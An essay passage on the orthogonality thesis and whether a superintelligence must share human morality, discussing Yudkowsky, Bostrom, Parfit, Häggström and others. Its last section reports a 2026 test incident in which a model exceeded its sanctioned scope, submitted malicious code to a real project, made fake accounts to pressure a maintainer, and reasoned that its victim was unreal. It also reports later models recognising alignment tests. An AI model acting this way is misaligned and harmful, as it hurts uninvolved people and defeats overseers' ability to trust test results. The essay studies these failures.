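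Chappell was not satisfied either. He had meant to stipulate that Bob's morality does prohibit abortion, and he thought Sally could still disagree with Bob, even if no argument could ever move either of them. In his view, the concept of morality involves standards shared by all fully reasonable agents. Humans are not fully reasonable, and some may be incurably unreasonable, so he would say that a person can be mistaken even if no argument could correct them. This form of realism is compatible with Yudkowsky's thesis about persuasion.

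A commenter called Carl replied that Chappell's standard of reasonableness itself needs a justification. A pencil maximizer with a superhuman understanding of human ethics would count as unreasonable by that standard, but Chappell had given no reason to adopt it except that it was his own, or his culture's or his species'. Chappell answered that he treats "reasonable" as a basic notion, without defining it, and holds that there are brute facts about what is reasonable. His best evidence is that a mind like the anti-Laplace reasoner seems plainly unreasonable, even though it may obey Bayes's rule and pursue its goals efficiently. So good thinking must involve more than updating correctly and choosing effective means, and Chappell believes that the further standards include moral ones.

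The example shows that we need some standards of reasonableness beyond Bayes's rule. Yudkowsky needs them too, since he calls some priors less reasonable than others. But the step to moral standards is weaker. The anti-Laplace reasoner will be wrong about the next ball out of the barrel, and drawing the ball will reveal the error, but the pencil maximizer may never be shown wrong in this way. Chappell can correctly reply that one can be wrong without being found out. He is then relying on a judgment about reasonableness that, as Chappell would readily admit, the pencil maximizer does not share.

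### Knowing what is right without caring

Yudkowsky does reject one moral theory, which he calls "universalist moral internalism" on Arbital. It holds that, by the definition of rightness, knowing what is right must motivate any being. Philosophers more often use "moral internalism" for a weaker claim about the speaker, that when I call something right, I am saying in part that it motivates me. Clippy is not a counterexample to the weaker claim, because it need never call anything right.

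The grey man alone does not refute the universalist view, because he produces a mind that rejects an argument, and the view is only about minds that know what is right. A counterexample would be a mind that accepts the moral conclusion but does not act on it, like the one in Yudkowsky's "fuzzle" example. One could build such a mind by moving the grey man to a later transistor, between the mind's judgment and its decision to act.

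Arbital lists several ways to deal with the conflict. A universalist could say that the reasoning about paperclip maximizers has a hidden flaw, or that any such machine must have some defect that makes it less capable. Both are substantive claims, and anyone who makes one has to say what the flaw or defect is. A universalist could also refuse to call Clippy intelligent, or deny that it truly understands what is right even though it can predict everything humans say on the subject, but neither move would make Clippy less powerful.

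That leaves two ways of accepting that Clippy knows what is right and is unmoved. One is nihilism. If a true moral argument must move everyone, and no moral argument moves Clippy, then no moral argument is true. Yudkowsky thinks this undermines itself, because Clippy would not give up its own aim just because that aim failed to move everyone. That is a fair point about Clippy, but it will not trouble a human nihilist who thinks morality requires universal appeal. The better objection is that the nihilist need not accept that requirement. The second way is to drop it, as Yudkowsky does. Many realists never accepted it. They hold that people can know what is right and not care, and they see Clippy as an extreme case of this.

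In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) shows how even a universalist could accept such a machine. Suppose there are objective moral facts, any fully rational agent would grasp them, and anyone who fully grasps them is motivated to act on them. An agent might still be excellent at predicting, planning and choosing means to its ends but lack some other faculty needed for full rationality or for understanding the moral facts. Clippy could be such an agent. Bostrom can leave open whether moral realism is true, because he wants to know what intelligent systems would do, and a system can be very powerful without being rational in this fuller sense. Anyone who thinks the missing faculty comes automatically with great intelligence would have to argue for that separately.

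### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's example of Future-Tuesday-Indifference, which Bostrom quotes, tests whether an agent can reason well and still want the wrong things. It describes a man who cares about his future experiences in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony as much as anyone would. The example is about prudence rather than morality, because it concerns only the man's own pain. Parfit thought the man's preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and claims only that the man need not be unintelligent.

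The man's planning may be flawed. On Monday he would pay to swap a mild pain on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to swap back. He would end up with the original pain and less money. If he foresees this, he can refuse the first trade or arrange on Monday that he can't reverse it, so his odd preference need not make him a bad planner. This objection doesn't apply to Clippy, because its goal is the same every day.

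Sharon Street defended such agents, whom she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics", in a 2009 paper on Future-Tuesday-Indifference. She argues that if the man's attitudes fit together and he has overlooked nothing, he is making no mistake, because what a person has reason to do ultimately depends on that person's own values. Parfit held that the agony gives the man a reason to avoid it, whatever he wants on Monday. Street and Parfit can agree on every fact about how the man thinks and what he will do, and both can accept that no argument would move him.

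## Does it follow that a superintelligence need not share human morality?

The 2008 post shows that for any moral argument, some possible mind rejects it. People who worry about AI usually want to claim more than this. They may claim that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, could be unmoved by morality, or that the superintelligence people actually build will be. Neither claim follows directly from the post. The mind that rejects an argument might not be a superintelligence, and even if a superintelligence could reject it, people might never build one that does.

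Even if every argument is rejected by some possible mind, it also doesn't follow that a single mind could reject them all. A superintelligence that did not share our morality would have to remain unpersuaded by every moral argument it met, including any it came up with itself. And since the people Yudkowsky was answering expected only sufficiently advanced minds to obey such arguments, his reply requires a mind that is both advanced and unpersuaded.

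### The orthogonality thesis

The claim that such a mind is possible is part of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, and holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to logical possibility, so it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy.

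Bostrom's paper starts from a picture of the space of possible minds much like Yudkowsky's, and places the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill close together in it. He then quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk rather than the blog post. The quoted passage describes old science-fiction magazine covers showing a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would find her attractive. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, finds the orthogonality thesis implicit in the same chapter and credits Bostrom with first formalizing it. The shared picture is not evidence that Bostrom got the thesis from the blog post.

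Arbital lists the size of mind design space first among its arguments for the orthogonality thesis. The list runs roughly from oldest to newest, and from arguments for a weak version of the thesis to arguments for a strong one. Arbital concedes that, for a sceptic, the size of the space supports at most an "ultraweak" version, on which the minds that want paperclips might all be defective.

### Making cubes for pay

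A better argument begins with what people would do if aliens offered them a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they made. According to Arbital, they would have no special difficulty working out how to respond. They would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan that produces many. They would also keep growing food, since starving people make few paperclips. All of this depends on questions of fact, and a mind that can answer them for pay could also exist in a version that acts on the answers without being paid.

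Yudkowsky and Soares give a newer version in *Orthogonality*, with microscopic titanium cubes in place of paperclips. Someone who has to sell cubes to feed a family will keep making them even if cubes are boring. They argue that for every mind that could make cubes efficiently for a large enough payment, there is another possible mind with the same calculations "hooked right into the action system". If this second mind were smart enough, it could work out which action is most moral better than any human and get top marks in a written ethics exam, but it would still choose its actions by how many cubes they produce.

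The cube maker is a stronger example than the little grey man, who overrules a mind at a single point. The cube maker can accept every moral argument it hears and go on making cubes, so its builders do not need a new trapdoor for each argument. It also better meets Phil Goetz's demand that a mind be able to pursue goals in the real world. An agent that rejects the laws of physics will soon fail at something, but the cube maker knows everything the paid worker knows.

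The argument supports two versions of the orthogonality thesis. Weak orthogonality is the claim that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. Strong orthogonality is the further claim that this agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because pursuing the goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. Neither version covers impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

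Strong orthogonality would be false if a paperclip maximizer needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing that its goal was pointless, and this made it a worse planner than a superintelligence that made paperclips for pay. Arbital argues that a paperclip maximizer can do science because science leads to more paperclips. This is a reply to the worry that a lack of curiosity would be a similar handicap, since people who love science tend to be better at it. If we can see that more curiosity would help the machine, it can see that too.

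It is harder to show that the goal would survive while the machine rewrote itself. The Arbital article gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees the murders and does not want them. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to start caring about people if that meant fewer paperclips. The machine therefore has a motive to keep its goal, but that does not guarantee the goal will survive many rewrites. The article also cites mathematical designs for agents that keep their goals when they reflect on themselves, and these work with any goal the designer picks. As of early 2017, however, they needed an impractical amount of computing time.

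In the comments there, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high. He thought it was too high even for a weaker version, in which the agent need only be half as efficient as the best possible one, though he would call that version at least "very likely". He added that if orthogonality failed, human values seemed much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that a powerful mind could not pursue efficiently. If he is right, the strong thesis could be false in a way that makes a superintelligence less likely to share human values.

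### Could a superintelligence discover morality?

Moral realists can hope that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and change its goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a 2023 essay, argues that Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on Tuesdays would start to care if he were fully rational. Similarly, it argues, a machine vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The machine would also have to learn mathematics to take over the world, and the essay argues that a mind that can discover mathematical facts should be able to discover moral ones. It puts the probability that moral realism is true at about 85%, and that the orthogonality thesis is true at near 50%.

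The essayist is unimpressed that we can imagine an arbitrarily smart paperclip maximizer, because we can also imagine a mind that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it denies, and we should still expect a real AI to accept evolution. This reply concerns which minds people are likely to build, and does not show that a paperclip maximizer is impossible. One commenter drew the same distinction, calling the thesis obviously true of what one could build in principle, but obviously false if it means that every combination of intelligence and goal is equally easy to build.

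The essay is less convincing about why the machine would act on what it learned. Bostrom had pointed out that even if beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them. The essayist answers that engineers train AIs rather than writing desires into them directly, and that anyone who had experienced pleasure would see that it was better than paperclips. But training can produce strong desires too, as evolution did. The appeal to pleasure also assumes that the machine can feel pleasure or learn its value some other way, and that it would then care about what it had learned.

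Häggström was answering a related argument by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They reason that a superintelligence outdoes us in virtually every domain, including ethics, and would therefore see how wrong it is to kill everyone for paperclips. Häggström agrees that the machine could consider this idea, but considering an idea doesn't mean accepting it. A more intelligent mind can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely to believe it. And if a paperclip maximizer asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard of "better", and its standard is the number of paperclips.

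The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above this narrow standard. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must always have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not simply to maximize them. He later admitted that this reply is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he was defending.

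He also gives a case where a paperclip maximizer would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds, unless the maximizer agrees to care about ecosystems instead. If it agrees, the more powerful AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer accepts because that way there will be more paperclips. So final goals can change, but in this case the maximizer changes its goal to serve the old one.

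Häggström says moral truth could have the same effect as the threat only if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent that knows it acts on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The last condition is close to what Yudkowsky calls universalist moral internalism. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but does not rule it out.

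Even if it is true, the superintelligence might not share *human* morality. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example, in which the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way of turning matter into pleasure, so a machine that knew and followed the true morality would replace us with something more efficient. The 2023 essayist accepts this consequence, writing that if killing us is objectively good, then we should be killed, but it may not reassure someone who wants the machine to care about human beings.

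Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, restates the realist hope as "natural alignment". She thinks there is "a decent chance, and not certainty" that humans and AI would agree about moral truths if those truths are like mathematical ones. She also says that recognizing an obligation does not force anyone to act on it, since a free agent can choose to do wrong. Yet she concludes that if moral truth is objective, an AI that is a real agent would depart from our values only where ours are mistaken. That does not follow if the AI can see what is right and choose otherwise, unless being a real moral agent already includes choosing well.

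Sekatskaya has another argument for moral convergence that does not need moral realism. Social beings may arrive at similar norms because they face similar problems, just as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes. For example, a group whose members freely kill each other is unlikely to last. But a rule against killing members of one's own group protects humans only if the machines count us as members. Sekatskaya also makes the result depend on cooperation remaining mutually beneficial, and a superintelligence might not need us.

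She recognizes the risk that such a machine would delete its moral sense, but replies that a being may refuse changes that would lead it to harm what it values. Gandhi refuses the pill for this reason. The same motive would help preserve concern for humans in a machine that already had it, but it would equally preserve a goal of making paperclips.

### Goals that last

The goals a superintelligence could end up with might be limited without being limited to human morality. Häggström, crediting Stuart Armstrong, treats a superintelligence's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, and they all end at the true morality if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. There could also be some number of end points in between, or a path might never settle. If there were only a few possible end points,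 designers would have to find out which were good and give the machine a starting goal that led to one of them. Even if a love of paperclips proved unstable, concern for humans might be unstable too.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, defends a view of this kind. Its writer agrees that no argument compels every mind, and lists Yudkowsky's 2008 post as "the standard objection to moral convergence by pure reason". The writer also accepts that the space of possible minds includes a brilliant paperclip maximizer, but doubts that training, self-modification and competition would produce one.

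The reason given is that even a simple goal takes continual work to interpret. "Paperclip" is a concept from everyday human life, and a machine whose understanding of physics keeps changing must keep working out what it refers to. Rivals that value intelligence and power for their own sake would avoid this work, so over time they would tend to win. The writer does not expect this to help us, because a mind devoted to becoming more intelligent could be completely indifferent to whether humans survive.

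It matters a great deal how much of a superintelligence's thinking goes into translating the word "paperclip", and the post does not estimate this. If the share is tiny, a lucky start could easily matter more. The writer admits that a machine with a dull goal might get far enough ahead to eliminate its rivals, which would end selection between them. The writer replies that the machine would still need great intelligence to stay in control. But it could value that intelligence only as a means, as the paperclip maximizer values science.

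One commenter objected that the post was arguing against a claim that isn't part of the thesis. The commenter said that both the weak and the strong forms are about what someone who deeply understood intelligence could build from scratch, and accepted that competition makes some goals more likely than others. The commenter was less sure that the strong form holds for every goal, and gave the hard case of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. Another commenter questioned whether selection favours intelligence at all, since ants do very well without much of it, and vast numbers of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might outcompete a few clever ones. The writer answered that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe.

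The first commenter reads the thesis correctly, but the post could still be right about which minds will exist. That question matters most to people who have to live with those minds.

### What current models do

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about the minds people build. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, though no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake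 accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about its situation. With about four additions, most of its answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope. When allowed to carry on, it still attacked every time, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a "DO NOT ATTACK" section, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

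Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question, since just three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 looks a little like the cube maker that passes its ethics exam, but a machine that cared only about cubes would not need to persuade itself that its victims were unreal, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. It gave its good answers when the researchers questioned it separately. In its written reasoning during the attacks, it often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, or did not mention harm at all. It commonly inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi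 and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which favours finishing tasks caused it, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect.

Other researchers see signs that trained models take on human morality. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people's knowledge and values are intertwined in the text they write, so a language model that learns to imitate the text learns both. It concludes that the assumption that knowledge and values are independent does not apply to these models.

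*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some supporting evidence. It identifies patterns of activity inside models that correspond to different kinds of moral concern, and finds that they emerge during pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. Later training only adjusts them. Altering the patterns directly changed the model's moral behaviour in predictable ways, so they do more than store facts about what humans believe.

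Greater capability does not seem to bring models closer to ordinary human judgment. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which models judged 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Each company's larger and more capable models were further from the Americans' judgments than its smaller ones. That doesn't make the larger models less moral, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if models converged on human morality as they improved.

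None of this refutes weak orthogonality, which requires only that one suitable agent be possible. Arbital explicitly allows that some kinds of AI cannot take on every goal, and language models could be one of them. The findings matter more for predicting what people will build. The incident is a reason not to rely on values a model has absorbed, because Mythos 5 could give the right moral answer and still attack.

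We can't infer from either body of evidence what a superintelligence would do. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity exercises, and their findings may not apply to other tasks, let alone to a much more capable machine. If rewarding task completion caused the attacks, different training might prevent them. The moral patterns in language models come from imitating people, and a superintelligence might learn mostly in some other way or rewrite what it had learned.

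Even good behaviour in today's models is hard to interpret. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did. But the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognize that they were being tested for alignment, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was due to this recognition.
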